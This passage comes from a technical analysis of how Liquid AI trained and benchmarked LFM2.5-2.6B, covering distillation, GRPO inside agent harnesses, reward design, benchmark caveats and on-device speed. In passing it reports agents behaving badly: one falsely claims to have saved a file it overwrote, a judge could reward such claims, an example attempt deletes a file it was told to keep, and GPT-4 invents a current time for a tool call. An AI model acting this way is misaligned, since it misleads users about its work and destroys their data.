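| MOPD with Liang and colleagues' changes | Not tested | 97% |

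The two columns use slightly different averages, and Ma and colleagues do not say whether they kept only correct answers for fine-tuning, but the pattern is still clear. With close teachers, every method except plain averaging did well, and MOPD did best. With distant teachers, task arithmetic beat plain MOPD, and only the improved recipe recovered nearly everything. Liquid AI's choice of MOPD was reasonable, but it does not by itself mean that the final model kept most of what the specialists had learned.

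The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model distilled from twelve specialists, explains that copying answers can fall short because the student model gets no guidance in the situations its own mistakes create. For example, an agent that opens the wrong file has to notice and recover, but a specialist's successful run may never include that mistake.

On-policy distillation has trouble with long tasks as well. Li and colleagues found that a teacher's feedback became less reliable further into an answer, and instability began in the later tokens and spread back to earlier ones. They question whether the method can handle long agent runs. Ma and colleagues report more encouraging results for MiMo-V2-Flash, where distillation raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, from 67.8% to 73.4%, close to the teacher's 74.2%. But that model has 309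 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as LFM2.5-2.6B.

Ma and colleagues also repeated the procedure, training new specialists in two domains from the distilled student and distilling again. This raised the share of the original gains from 94% to 99%. Liquid AI describes only one round of distillation, followed by training on complete tasks.

### Reinforcement learning inside real harnesses

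In the last stage, the model works through realistic office tasks, such as researching a question, analysing data, managing documents or automating a series of steps. For each task, the training system picks OpenClaw, Hermes Agent or another harness at random, runs it in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) until the agent finishes, and scores the result.

Each harness has its own system prompt, tools and way of arranging a conversation, so a model that does well in one may not do well in another. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with the same algorithm in four coding harnesses. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 22.6 points with Codex, 6.2 with Pi, 4.8 with Claude Code and 0.6 with Qwen Code. Qwen's developers may already have trained the model for their own harness, which would have left less to gain there.

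*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of training to raise Qwen3.5-9B's score on the same test from 41.8% to 56.4% with only 6,000 training examples. These results make it plausible that the stage helped LFM2.5-2.6B, although both teams trained for coding, which Liquid AI doesn't recommend its model for. Picking harnesses at random should also keep the model from adapting too closely to any one of them. Some of Liquid AI's benchmarks run in a harness that the company also used in training, which affects how to interpret those scores.

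### GRPO with four attempts

Liquid AI used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It is a variant of an older algorithm, PPO, which usually trains a second model to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO saves that memory by having the model try the same task several times and comparing the attempts with each other:

```
advantage = (reward - group mean) / group standard deviation
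```

Suppose an agent has to gather sales figures from several files and write a summary, and makes four attempts. The rewards here are invented:

| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct summary with all sources | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.18 |
| Correct summary with one source missing | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.59 |
| Wrong total | 0.4 | -0.1 | -0.29 |
| Deletes a file it was told to keep | 0.0 | -0.5 | -1.47 |

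The mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation is the square root of (0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.25) / 4, or about 0.34. Training makes the tokens in the first two attempts more likely and those in the last two less likely, in proportion to the advantage, with a limit on how much a single update can change.

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If an attempt that scores well included a pointless search, training makes that search more likely too, and only many other attempts can correct this. On-policy distillation scores each token separately but depends on a teacher's judgement, whereas GRPO needs no teacher for the task, only a way to score the result.

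If all four attempts get the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. This is a serious problem for a small model facing hard tasks. With a reward of either 0 or 1, a model that succeeds 5% of the time fails all four attempts in 81% of groups. At a 30% success rate, that falls to 24%. The earlier stages make the last one more productive by giving it a model that already succeeds some of the time. Partial credit, as in the example, also helps. Liquid AI hasn't published its group size.

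Dividing by the standard deviation is controversial. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the division gives too much weight to very easy and very hard tasks. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a group with seven successes and one failure has a standard deviation of 0.33, so dividing by it triples the differences from the mean. In a group with four successes and four failures, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it only doubles them. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out.

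*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the extra weight follows from what GRPO in effect maximizes with large groups, which is a different function of the success rate that rises steeply near 0% and near 100%. Improving a task's success rate from 5% to 6% therefore counts for more than improving it from 50% to 51%. That could suit a small model that is only beginning to solve a task, but it also gives extra weight to tasks the model has nearly mastered. Liquid AI says only that it used GRPO, without naming a variant.

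### How Liquid AI scores a run

The reward depends on the outcome of a run and has three parts. A language model grades the result against a rubric, programs check whatever can be tested automatically, and the third part is a "hard safety gate".

Training needs the judge because no simple program can determine whether a summary is clear or a piece of research is complete. But a confident final message can mislead a judge. If an agent claims it saved a file, a program can check whether the file exists and has the right contents. If the judge receives only the final message, training could reward false claims like the one an early user reported about an overwritten file. Liquid AI has not said what information the judge receives, which model it is, or how much its grade counts compared with the automatic checks.

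Liquid AI does not define the safety gate either. The name suggests that a forbidden action cancels the reward no matter how good the rest of the work is, as in the fourth attempt above. The announcement doesn't list the forbidden actions or report how often they triggered the gate, and it omits other safety information about the model.

An outcome-based reward also doesn't measure how the agent reached the outcome. An agent that accepts badly formatted data but happens to produce the right total gets the same reward as one that notices the problem. To teach the model to check tool results, the developer has to include tasks in which skipping this check leads to a wrong outcome.

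### How the proxy records a run

A harness such as OpenClaw is a complete program with its own loop, which developers once had to rebuild inside their training software. Liquid AI avoids this by placing a proxy program between the harness and the model. The harness connects to the proxy as it would to an ordinary model server, so it runs unmodified.

Xu and colleagues describe their own system, which works on the same principle. The harness sends a request, which the proxy translates into a standard format and passes to the software running the model. The proxy then records the prompt and answer tokens, along with the probability of each answer token, and sends the answer back in the format the harness expects.

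In Liquid AI's system, SGLang runs the model, the sandbox service runs the harness, and a training engine updates the parameters. The open-source framework verl coordinates the process by starting the runs, collecting the records and rewards, and passing them to the training engine. The updated model then produces the next runs.

### When the tokens do not match

The proxy has to record tokens because a harness stores the conversation as text, and the same text can split into tokens in more than one way. He and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "having" as the two tokens "h" and "aving". When the harness sends the conversation back for the next step, the tokenizer may split the word into "hav" and "ing". If the developer trained on the second version, the update would change the probabilities of tokens that the model never chose.

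Differences can also come from the chat template or the software that handles tool calls. The software could easily cause them with LFM2.5-2.6B, because the model writes calls in a Python-like style by default, according to Liquid AI's model card, while many harnesses exchange calls as JSON. The server then has to convert each call to JSON and back again for the next prompt. A changed space or quotation mark in either conversion would produce different tokens.

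Liquid AI lists checks for token mismatches and for "linear trajectory consistency". The second presumably tests whether each new prompt continues the previous prompt and answer without changing them. The company has not explained what happens when a run fails, and other developers handle this in different ways:

- *Occamy-1.0* (2026) keeps the run for inspection but excludes it from training.
- He and colleagues split the run into separate training samples at the point of the mismatch.
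- *ClawGym II* (2026) builds its records directly from the tokens the model generated and never converts the harness's text back into tokens for training.
- According to He and colleagues, verl's agent component, Uni-Agent, puts the original tokens back into the next prompt. This keeps the record continuous, but the model is then trained on a slightly different prompt from the one it answered.

In He and colleagues' coding runs, only 36% of attempts remained in one piece, and the average attempt produced 2.4 samples. Mismatches caused only some of the breaks, since some harnesses also summarize old messages or start helper agents. Discarding every broken attempt would therefore lose a lot of data, and the longest and hardest attempts would probably be lost at the highest rate.

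Splitting attempts into samples can distort the group mean in GRPO. If the best attempt in the sales example were split into three samples and each counted separately, the mean would rise from 0.5 to 0.63. The second attempt would then be only 0.07 above the mean instead of 0.2, even though no attempt had changed. He et al. therefore recommend computing the mean over whole attempts.

### A routing check for other models

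Liquid AI also lists Rollout Routing Replay (R3) among the features of its proxy. R3 is for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many "expert" networks. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* that small rounding differences between the software that runs a model and the software that trains it can change which experts are chosen. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. R3 records the choices made during the run and reuses them in training. This halved the divergence between the two programs, bringing it close to that of a dense model.

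LFM2.5-2.6B is dense, so it has no routing to replay. Liquid AI probably mentions R3 because the same system can train its mixture-of-experts models. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a similar proxy and uses R3 only for mixture-of-experts models.

In a dense model, rounding can still make a token's probability in training slightly different from its probability during the run. *ClawGym II* corrects for this by weighting each token by its training probability divided by its probability during the run. If a token had a probability of 0.50 during the run and 0.49 in training, its weight would be 0.98. Liquid AI doesn't mention such a correction.

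### How much each stage contributed

Liquid AI has not published an ablation (an experiment that removes one part of the training to measure its effect) or the model's scores between stages. Outsiders can't measure each stage's effect themselves, because the company released only the checkpoints from before the first stage and after the last.

Other laboratories' results for both harness training and MOPD vary too much to provide an estimate. The model's strength at following instructions could come from its specialist teacher or from seven times as much fine-tuning data.

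Users also cannot tell what causes a weakness. The commenter whose file the model overwrote said on Liquid AI's Hugging Face article that the model worked well at first but later failed at basic tasks such as listing files. The cause could be unreliable teacher feedback on long texts, too few long tasks in the last stage, or the model's size. Comparing scores from before and after the last stage, in a harness that Liquid AI had not used for training, would show whether that stage taught general agent skills or mainly familiarity with particular harnesses.

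## The benchmark results published at release

Liquid AI published LFM2.5-2.6B's scores in a single table, next to those of two Gemma 4 models from Google and two Qwen3.5 models from Alibaba. Liquid AI ran all five models itself on twelve tests.

### The August table

The figures in brackets are total parameters. A higher score is better in every row.

| Test | LFM2.5-2.6B (2.69B) | Gemma 4 E2B (5.1B) | Gemma 4 E4B (8B) | Qwen3.5-4B (4.7B) | Qwen3.5-9B (9.7B) | LFM2.5-2.6B's rank |
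|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | -29.50 | -74.47 | -49.03 | -54.30 | -50.43 | 1 |
| AIME25 | 51.87 | 26.33 | 34.27 | 49.33 | 56.07 | 2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 59.41 | 54.92 | 63.77 | 60.85 | 69.86 | 4 |
| IFBench | 59.17 | 34.08 | 39.24 | 48.40 | 56.47 | 1 |
| Multi-IF | 80.07 | 69.44 | 77.35 | 55.67 | 62.55 | 1 |
| IFStruct | 85.49 | 64.85 | 76.65 | 36.25 | 78.50 | 1 |
| BFCLv4 | 56.88 | 36.98 | 46.39 | 50.56 | 60.13 | 2 |
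| ToolSandbox | 77.83 | 52.40 | 65.00 | 75.55 | 76.44 | 1 |
| τ³-Bench Banking | 5.67 | 3.35 | 4.12 | 5.45 | 5.15 | 1 |
| Claw-Eval average (EN) | 62.85 | 53.14 | 58.02 | 62.28 | 66.53 | 2 |
| PinchBench | 68.22 | 44.24 | 55.09 | 71.26 | 71.45 | 3 |
| BrowseComp+ (OpenClaw) | 26.89 | 8.31 | 15.90 | 24.46 | 27.23 | 2 |

LFM2.5-2.6B came first on six tests and second on four. It was third on PinchBench, behind both Qwen models, and fourth on LiveCodeBench, ahead of only the smaller Gemma.

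### What the tests ask

LFM2.5-2.6B ranks first on AA-Omniscience because of how often it declines to answer, though Liquid AI says in its Hugging Face article that the model "leads on knowledge".

AIME25 consists of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME contest, each with a whole-number answer. The scores of LFM2.5-2.6B and Qwen3.5-9B differ by little more than one problem. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from programming contests. According to LLM Stats, it records each problem's release date so that developers can test a model on problems newer than its training text. A program runs the model's code to check whether it works.

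Three tests measure how well a model follows instructions. One, IFBench, sets precise conditions on the answer, such as using a certain word at least three times. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench because most models had learned the few kinds of condition in older tests and did badly on new ones. Another, Multi-IF, adds instructions over several turns of a conversation, in several languages. In both, programs check whether the answer meets the conditions.

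The third, IFStruct, requires structured data in JSON or YAML. One example prompt in Liquid AI's *IFStruct* asks for exactly three poetry anthologies, each with a title, an editor and three or four poems. Every poem needs a title, a poet, a text with its line breaks intact and a line count between 2 and 40. An answer passes only if it meets every structural condition, so even one extra field fails it. The quality of the poems does not affect the result.

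BFCLv4 is the fourth version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which is meant to measure whether a model calls functions correctly (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*). Early versions checked individual calls. The third version added tasks with several turns and steps, and the fourth added web search and memory, according to the project's software page, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. ToolSandbox also tests tool calls, but in a simulated phone whose settings the agent can change.

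The last four tests give the model longer jobs. Claw-Eval has 300 tasks, such as coordinating several office services, analysing video and advising a simulated client. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, score each attempt as follows:

```
score = safety × (a × completion + b × robustness),   a + b = 1
```

Completion measures how much of the task the agent finished, and robustness measures how well it recovers when a service fails. A forbidden action sets the safety score to zero, which makes the whole score zero. Programs check whatever they can, and a language model judges the rest. When Ye and colleagues used a language model as the only judge, it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the combined method found.

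PinchBench tests a model by having it run an OpenClaw agent that schedules meetings, sorts email, researches topics and manages files. Programs and a judge model grade the work. BrowseComp+ consists of hard research questions that the agent has to answer by searching a fixed collection of documents. In τ³-Bench Banking, which is derived from τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated bank customer and has to follow the bank's policies.

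### A ToolSandbox task from start to finish

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), built at Apple, contains 1,032 scenarios that draw on a set of 34 tools. In one, the user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off and the user doesn't mention it.

The agent has to ask for any missing details, such as the recipient and the text. It then looks up the phone number with `search_contacts` and calls `send_message`, which fails with a connection error. It has to infer from the error that cellular service is off, turn it on with `set_cellular_service` and send the message again. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, plays the user and ends the conversation when the task is complete or can't be completed.

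Lu and colleagues defined four milestones for this scenario:

1. The phone's settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent has called `search_contacts` with the right arguments, before or after the first milestone.
3. After both of these, the agent has called `send_message` with the right arguments.
4. The message database holds a message to exactly the right number, with roughly the right text.

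Each milestone gets a score from 0 to 1. The conversation is matched to the milestones, in their required order, as closely as possible, and the final score is the average for that match. If the agent does everything right but the text matches only 80%, the score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.95. An agent that finds the contact, tries to send the message and gives up after the error could still get about half, even though the message was never sent. A ToolSandbox average of 77.83 doesn't mean that the model completed 78% of the tasks.

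Some scenarios are harder. In one variant, the phone is also in low-battery mode, which blocks cellular service until the agent turns that mode off. In others, Lu and colleagues removed a tool that the task needs, to test whether the agent would report that it couldn't proceed. GPT-4 failed one of these, in which it had to calculate a time difference without any way of finding the current time. It made up a current time and used it in a tool call. Such a call is a "minefield", and it reduces the score for the whole conversation to zero.

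### Is it competitive with a model 3.6 times larger?

LFM2.5-2.6B beat Gemma 4 E2B on all twelve tests, Gemma 4 E4B on eleven and Qwen3.5-4B on ten. The claim about much larger models depends on its even split with Qwen3.5-9B:

| Test | LFM2.5-2.6B minus Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | +20.93 |
| Multi-IF | +17.52 |
| IFStruct | +6.99 |
| IFBench | +2.70 |
| ToolSandbox | +1.39 |
| τ³-Bench Banking | +0.52 |
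| BrowseComp+ | -0.34 |
| PinchBench | -3.23 |
| BFCLv4 | -3.25 |
| Claw-Eval | -3.68 |
| AIME25 | -4.20 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | -10.45 |

The four largest leads are all on instruction following and on declining to answer. Liquid AI built the model for work with tools and agents, but Qwen3.5-9B won four of the six tests of that work. LFM2.5-2.6B averaged 49.7 over the six, slightly behind Qwen3.5-9B (51.2), which is 3.6 times its size, and slightly ahead of Qwen3.5-4B (48.3), which is 1.7 times its size. An average of such different tests is crude, but this is a good result for a small model. Below the table, Liquid AI writes that larger models may suit complex agent tasks better.

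### Parameters that need little computation

Total parameter counts exaggerate LFM2.5-2.6B's size disadvantage against Gemma models. A table by Nanbeige, the developer of another small model, lists Gemma 4 E4B with 8 billion parameters in total but only about 4 billion outside its embeddings. Most of the extra parameters are in lookup tables, which take up storage but add little computation because the device reads only the entries for each token it processes.

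Excluding embeddings, LFM2.5-2.6B has about 2.4 billion parameters. Gemma 4 E4B is 1.6 times as large by this count, compared with three times by total parameters. Qwen3.5-9B, with about 8 billion parameters outside its embeddings, is still 3.3 times as large. The main claim holds up reasonably well, but beating the Gemma models is less surprising than it seems from their total parameter counts.

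### Near-zero scores on τ³-Bench Banking

Every model failed almost all the banking tasks, so first place in this row means very little. Four of the five scores exactly match a whole number of successes in 388 attempts, or four attempts at each of 97 tasks. If Liquid AI ran the test that way, LFM2.5-2.6B succeeded 22 times and Qwen3.5-9B 20 times. Chance could easily produce that difference, and could even explain the gap to Gemma 4 E2B, which succeeded 13 times.

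The row does contain useful information for a developer. None of these models should handle a bank's customers unsupervised.

### Liquid AI's own test

Liquid AI wrote IFStruct and published it in June, two months before releasing LFM2.5-2.6B. It also produced a separate set of training prompts in the same style and used them to train LFM2.5-350M, a much smaller model, by reinforcement learning. This raised the smaller model's IFStruct score from 21.10 to 44.90, above Qwen3.5-4B's. On StructEval, a structured-output test by other researchers, the same training added only about two points, and LFM2.5-350M remained 27 points behind Qwen3.5-4B. Training on these prompts can therefore raise a model's IFStruct score far more than its general skill at structured output. Liquid AI has not said whether it trained LFM2.5-2.6B on them.

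The score for Qwen3.5-4B also looks odd. It is 40 points below Gemma 4 E4B on IFStruct, but only 3 points below it on StructEval and 1 point below it on another outside test, the Structured Output Benchmark. A likely cause is how the IFStruct checker handles reasoning. According to Liquid AI's *IFStruct* page on Pipette, its benchmarking site, the checker removes reasoning between recognised markers. Any other visible reasoning makes an answer fail unless the data is in a marked code block. A model can therefore fail even when its data is correct. Developers who later reran the test found that Qwen3.5-4B's score depended heavily on these settings.

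Something similar may have happened on Multi-IF, where both Qwen models score below the smallest Gemma even though they beat it easily on IFBench. LFM2.5-2.6B's 2.70-point lead on IFBench is therefore the safest evidence that it follows instructions better than Qwen3.5-9B.

The standard IFStruct procedure makes one attempt at each of 2,000 prompts, so every score should be a multiple of 0.05. The four rivals' scores are, but LFM2.5-2.6B's 85.49 is not. Liquid AI may have averaged several runs for its own model. This wouldn't affect the ranking, because the nearest rival is seven points behind.

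### Tests in a familiar harness

Liquid AI trained LFM2.5-2.6B inside OpenClaw, and at least two of the tests also run there. The table lists OpenClaw as the harness for BrowseComp+, and PinchBench always uses it. This training should give the model an advantage over rivals that never trained with OpenClaw's tools and system prompt. It still came second and third on these tests, behind Qwen3.5-9B on both. The size of that gap in an unfamiliar harness is unknown.

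Ye and colleagues criticise PinchBench for a related reason. A score from a complete OpenClaw setup measures the model and the harness together, so the tester can't tell how much each contributed.

Ye and colleagues built their own Claw-Eval harness, modelled on OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude Code. Liquid AI doesn't say whether it used this harness. Claw-Eval's scoring closely resembles the reward Liquid AI used in training, which probably helps the model more on this test than on most.

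The PinchBench version is also unclear. According to Kilo's *PinchBench 2.0 is here*, version 1 had 23 tasks, at least one of them nearly impossible, and its grader sometimes started before the record of a run was complete. Version 2 fixed this and has 148 tasks. If the scores come from version 1, the 3-point gap between LFM2.5-2.6B and the Qwen models would be less than one task.

### Averages and reliability on Claw-Eval

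Claw-Eval counts an attempt as passed if it scores about 75 or higher, and Ye and colleagues report how many tasks a model passes in all three of its attempts. Liquid AI reports the average score instead. "EN" presumably means the English tasks, since *Reward Engine* (2026) describes tasks that exist in two languages. The model can't see images, so its average can't include the multimodal tasks either.

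The average makes weak agents look closer to strong ones. When the tester injects no failures, as in Ye and colleagues' main runs, every agent gets full marks for robustness. If robustness made up a fifth of the score, an agent that broke no rules would still get 20 points even if it achieved nothing.

Average scores can hide large differences in consistency. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), at another laboratory, counted only tasks that a model passed in all three attempts in *Nanbeige4.2-3B*. Qwen3.5-4B scored 36.9% and Gemma 4 E4B 15.9%, a gap of 21 points, compared with 4 points in Liquid AI's table. LFM2.5-2.6B has nearly the same average as Qwen3.5-4B, but this doesn't show that it is equally consistent, and consistency matters more than the average to somebody who leaves an agent running overnight.

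### Sampling settings

A footnote to the announcement gives the temperature and the longest permitted output for each test:

| Test | Temperature | Output limit in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BFCLv4 | 0.001 | 4,096 |
| ToolSandbox | 0 | 1,024 |
| PinchBench | 0.6 | 8,192 |
| τ³-Bench Banking and Claw-Eval | 0 (Qwen models: 0.6) | None |
| All others | 0.6 | 32,768 |

The exception for Qwen, meant to prevent doom loops, was fair because Qwen's developers recommend a temperature of 0.6. But the footnote lists no such exception for BFCLv4 and ToolSandbox, where the temperature was also zero or almost zero. Qwen3.5-4B looped on harder prompts in Liquid AI's July experiments. If the Qwen models also looped on ToolSandbox, their scores there are too low, which matters because LFM2.5-2.6B leads Qwen3.5-9B by only 1.39 points on that benchmark. The simulated user also adds some noise. Lu and colleagues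 found that GPT-4o made a mistake in that role in about 8% of conversations, at a similar rate for each agent they checked.

The limit of 1,024 tokens could also matter, because if reasoning counts towards it, a model that produces long reasoning may reach the limit before it makes a call. Liquid AI doesn't say whether the Gemma and Qwen models reasoned during the tests.

None of these runs used the temperature of 0.1 that Liquid AI recommends on the model card. The company also ran the tests with the server program vLLM, while most users will run a compressed copy on their own device. Liquid AI says in its introduction to Pipette that model cards typically report the quality of the full-precision weights.

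In a discussion on Liquid AI's Hugging Face page, developers asked for the remaining details they would need to reproduce the table, including the prompts, reasoning settings, random seeds, number of runs, judge models and OpenClaw version. Without these, outsiders can check the table only approximately.

### The dispute over missing rivals

A different objection came up on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One commenter had praised Liquid AI for designing for "reliable operation of tiny models" rather than shrinking a large one, and pointed out that LFM2.5-2.6B matched or beat much larger models in the table. Another replied that companies have a strong incentive to cherry-pick their own comparisons, because they can leave out any model that does better, and named Nanbeige4.2-3B and Ling-3.0-tiny.

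The complaint is weak for Ling-3.0-tiny, which came out on 6 August, two days after Liquid AI's table, according to LLMBase's *Ling 3.0 Tiny*. The model also needs a bigger device. Its developer, inclusionAI, reports peak memory use of about 8.3 GiB. It has 7.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active for each token. LFM2.5-8B-A1B would be the natural model to compare it with.

Nanbeige4.2-3B, released in July by the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, is a better example. It has about 4 billion parameters, or 3 billion without embeddings. Liquid AI and Boss Zhipin both published scores for LiveCodeBench v6, IFBench and PinchBench. They used different settings, so the table compares each model's scores with its own developer's scores for Qwen3.5-9B.

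| Test | LFM2.5-2.6B | Qwen3.5-9B, tested by Liquid AI | Difference | Nanbeige4.2-3B | Qwen3.5-9B, tested by Nanbeige | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 59.41 | 69.86 | -10.45 | 72.5 | 65.6 | +6.9 |
| IFBench | 59.17 | 56.47 | +2.70 | 54.6 | 54.1 | +0.5 |
| PinchBench | 68.22 | 71.45 | -3.23 | 74.7 | 68.2 | +6.5 |

Nanbeige4.2-3B looks much better at programming and probably better as an OpenClaw agent, while LFM2.5-2.6B has a small lead in following instructions. The PinchBench comparison is the least certain because Nanbeige used version 2 of the benchmark with Qwen3.7-Plus as the judge. Each company also tested its own model. Still, the objection seems right about Nanbeige4.2-3B, because on these figures it would have taken first place from Qwen3.5-9B on LiveCodeBench and PinchBench and moved LFM2.5-2.6B down a place on both.

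The two tables also suggest that Liquid AI didn't handicap the two Qwens and Gemma 4 E4B, the three rivals that appear in both, on the three tests. Liquid AI reported a higher score than Nanbeige did in eight of the nine cases. For Gemma 4 E4B on PinchBench, for example, Liquid AI reported 55.09 and Nanbeige reported 33.3.

The defence that Liquid AI designs for very small devices is also partly convincing. Nanbeige4.2-3B passes each token through its layers twice, which improves its answers without adding parameters. But it stores separate keys and values for each pass, which doubles the size of its KV cache. Yang and colleagues tried sharing the cache between passes, which halved it, but decided against this because it reduced the gains from the second pass.

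*Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) reports that the released model was at first unusable for agents at 16-bit precision on a computer with 32 GiB of memory. It needed five bug fixes and a change to how it read prompts, because its memory use otherwise ruled out the long reasoning that agent tasks require. LFM2.5-2.6B ran in llama.cpp and MLX from the first day. A developer with a good laptop and some patience might still prefer Nanbeige4.2-3B, but LFM2.5-2.6B is the safer choice on a phone.

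A third commenter asked why Qwen3.5-2B was missing. It is the Qwen model closest in size to LFM2.5-2.6B, so with it included, readers could have seen what a phone owner gains by choosing Liquid AI's model over one that needs similar memory. The omission probably did not hide a stronger model, since Qwen3.5-2B scored 33.15 on IFStruct in June, slightly below Qwen3.5-4B.

Liquid AI chose the tests as well as the rivals. One user on its Hugging Face page approved of skipping GPQA and MMLU, which cover science and general knowledge, for a model meant for agents. The lack of a long-input test is harder to justify. Nanbeige reports one, AA-LCR, and Liquid AI trained a specialist teacher for long context. The Hugging Face commenter whose file the model overwrote asked whether any of the evaluations would reveal the model's decline in long conversations, and no row in the August table isolates that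 effect.

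## Speed and memory on phones, laptops and servers

At release, Liquid AI reported that LFM2.5-2.6B decodes 220 tokens per second on Apple's M5 Max laptop chip, 113 on AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 and 30 on a phone. Other developers' tests make the M5 Max speed plausible. On a server with one Nvidia H100 chip, the company reported almost 15,000 tokens per second across many simultaneous requests. It also reported memory use below 2.5 GB, but this holds only for fairly short texts.

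### Speeds on users' own devices

The announcement lists all three device speeds under "CPU inference", but the M5 Max and Ryzen figures almost certainly come from the chips' graphics processors (GPUs). Liquid AI's *LFM2.5 Q4_0*, a post from the same month, labels its speed tests on both chips as GPU runs, with a 256-token prompt and 100 tokens of output. The phone in those tests, a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra, ran the model on its CPU and is probably also the phone behind the announcement's figure of 30.

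Several developers on Hugging Face timed the model after converting it to other formats. KikoCis used llama.cpp on a Mac. The users mlboydaisuke and visible-cx used Core AI, Apple's new framework for running models, and the LiteRT community used Google's software for small devices.

| Tester | Device | Bits per parameter | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| mlboydaisuke | M4 Max, GPU | 4 | 139 |
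| mlboydaisuke | M4 Max, GPU | 8 | 117 |
| KikoCis | Mac, GPU | 4 | 96 |
| KikoCis | Mac, GPU | 16 | 35 |
| LiteRT community | M4 Max, CPU | 4 | 44 |
| visible-cx | M2 Pro | 8 | 38 to 40 |
| LiteRT community | iPhone 17 Pro, CPU | 4 | about 20 |

None of them tested the M5 Max or the Ryzen chip, but 220 tokens per second on the M5 Max is believable given 139 on the older M4 Max, especially since mlboydaisuke's 4-bit copy is larger than most, with its vocabulary table kept at 16 bits. The CPU result on the M4 Max is less than a third as fast, so a laptop without a strong GPU will be far slower than Liquid AI's figures.

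### Why memory bandwidth limits decoding

To write one token, the processor has to read every parameter from memory, which means 5.4 GB at 16 bits. It then does only about two operations with each parameter, so it spends most of its time waiting for data. This sets a ceiling on speed:

```
most tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token
```

Apple sells the M4 Max in two versions, with memory bandwidths of 410 and 546 GB per second, and Liquid AI doesn't say which one it tested. The H100 in its release tests is the SXM5 version, which has a memory bandwidth of 3,350 GB per second.

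| Chip | Ceiling at 16 bits | Measured by Liquid AI | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 Max, 410 GB/s | 76 | 61 | 80% |
| M4 Max, 546 GB/s | 101 | 61 | 60% |
| H100 SXM5 | 620 | 323 | 52% |

The H100 needs at least 1.6 milliseconds to read the parameters, but each token took 3.1 milliseconds. Much of the difference probably comes from fixed overhead that faster memory doesn't reduce, such as starting the separate calculations in each of the 30 layers.

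Cheaper machines have much less bandwidth. According to Apfelpatient, the basic M4 reads 120 GB per second and the basic M5 reads 153, so they can generate at most 22 and 28 tokens per second with the 16-bit model. Prefill depends more on computing power than on bandwidth, because the processor reads the parameters once for many prompt tokens.

### What 4-bit storage changes

Storing the parameters in fewer bits, called quantization, raises the maximum speed because the processor has less to read. Liquid AI's figure of 220 tokens per second must come from a quantized copy, since reading the full 5.4 GB for each token would require almost 1,200 GB per second, more than any laptop chip can read.

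A "4-bit" file uses more than 4 bits per parameter because it also stores scaling factors and keeps some parts at higher precision. KikoCis's standard version averages about 4.9 bits and takes up 1.67 GB, less than a third of the size of the 16-bit file. It ran 2.8 times as fast as the 16-bit file, slightly less than the 3.2 times expected from the difference in size. A 3-bit version was smaller but slower, at 88 tokens per second instead of 96, probably because the processor has to unpack the compressed numbers before using them. On the M4 Max's CPU, which has less computing power, the LiteRT community's version ran only 15% faster at 4 bits than at 8.

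Compressing the model to 4 bits also makes it slightly worse. Q4_0 is the fastest 4-bit format in Liquid AI's tests and the least accurate. The company therefore trained a Q4_0 copy to imitate the 16-bit model. This recovered 48.4% of the loss and brought the copy to 96.6% of the original's average score on seven tests, which implies a loss of about 6.6% before the training. The LiteRT community's 4-bit copy, made without such training, solved 83 of 100 school mathematics problems, compared with 92 for the 16-bit model.

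### Does it fit in 2.5 GB?

Liquid AI didn't give a context length for its 2.5 GB figure, but the figure can't apply to the full 128K window. KikoCis's 4-bit file and a full 16-bit KV cache (2.15 GB) total 3.8 GB before counting working memory.

The closest published measurement, from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026), is a peak memory use of 2.3 GB at 4K tokens for a 4-bit copy on an iPhone 17 Pro. Liquid AI ran the test with its Pipette software, and Artificial Analysis checked the method. According to Liquid AI's *Performance Methodology*, Pipette makes the context window just large enough for the prompt and generates a single token, so it reserves no memory for a longer conversation.

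At 4K tokens, the KV cache takes up only 0.07 GB. If everything else stays the same, the total grows like this:

| Tokens in the window | KV cache | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.07 GB | 2.3 GB (measured) |
| 16,384 | 0.27 GB | 2.5 GB (estimate) |
| 32,768 | 0.54 GB | 2.8 GB (estimate) |
| 131,072 | 2.15 GB | 4.4 GB (estimate) |

The claim should therefore hold up to about 16,000 tokens, which is enough for a short task but not for an agent that reads several long documents. An 8-bit cache would reduce total memory use with a full context window to about 3.3 GB.

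Memory figures also depend on what each counter includes. In one of visible-cx's runs on the M2 Pro, one counter showed 0.46 GB, too little to include the 3.6 GB of parameters, and another showed 7.30 GB. Liquid AI's *Limitations and Future Directions* warns that the Ryzen chip's main counter misses most of the memory its GPU uses. It is therefore safer to compare models on one device than to compare results across devices.

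### How long a phone user waits

If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before a tool call, the user's wait at 30 tokens per second is

```
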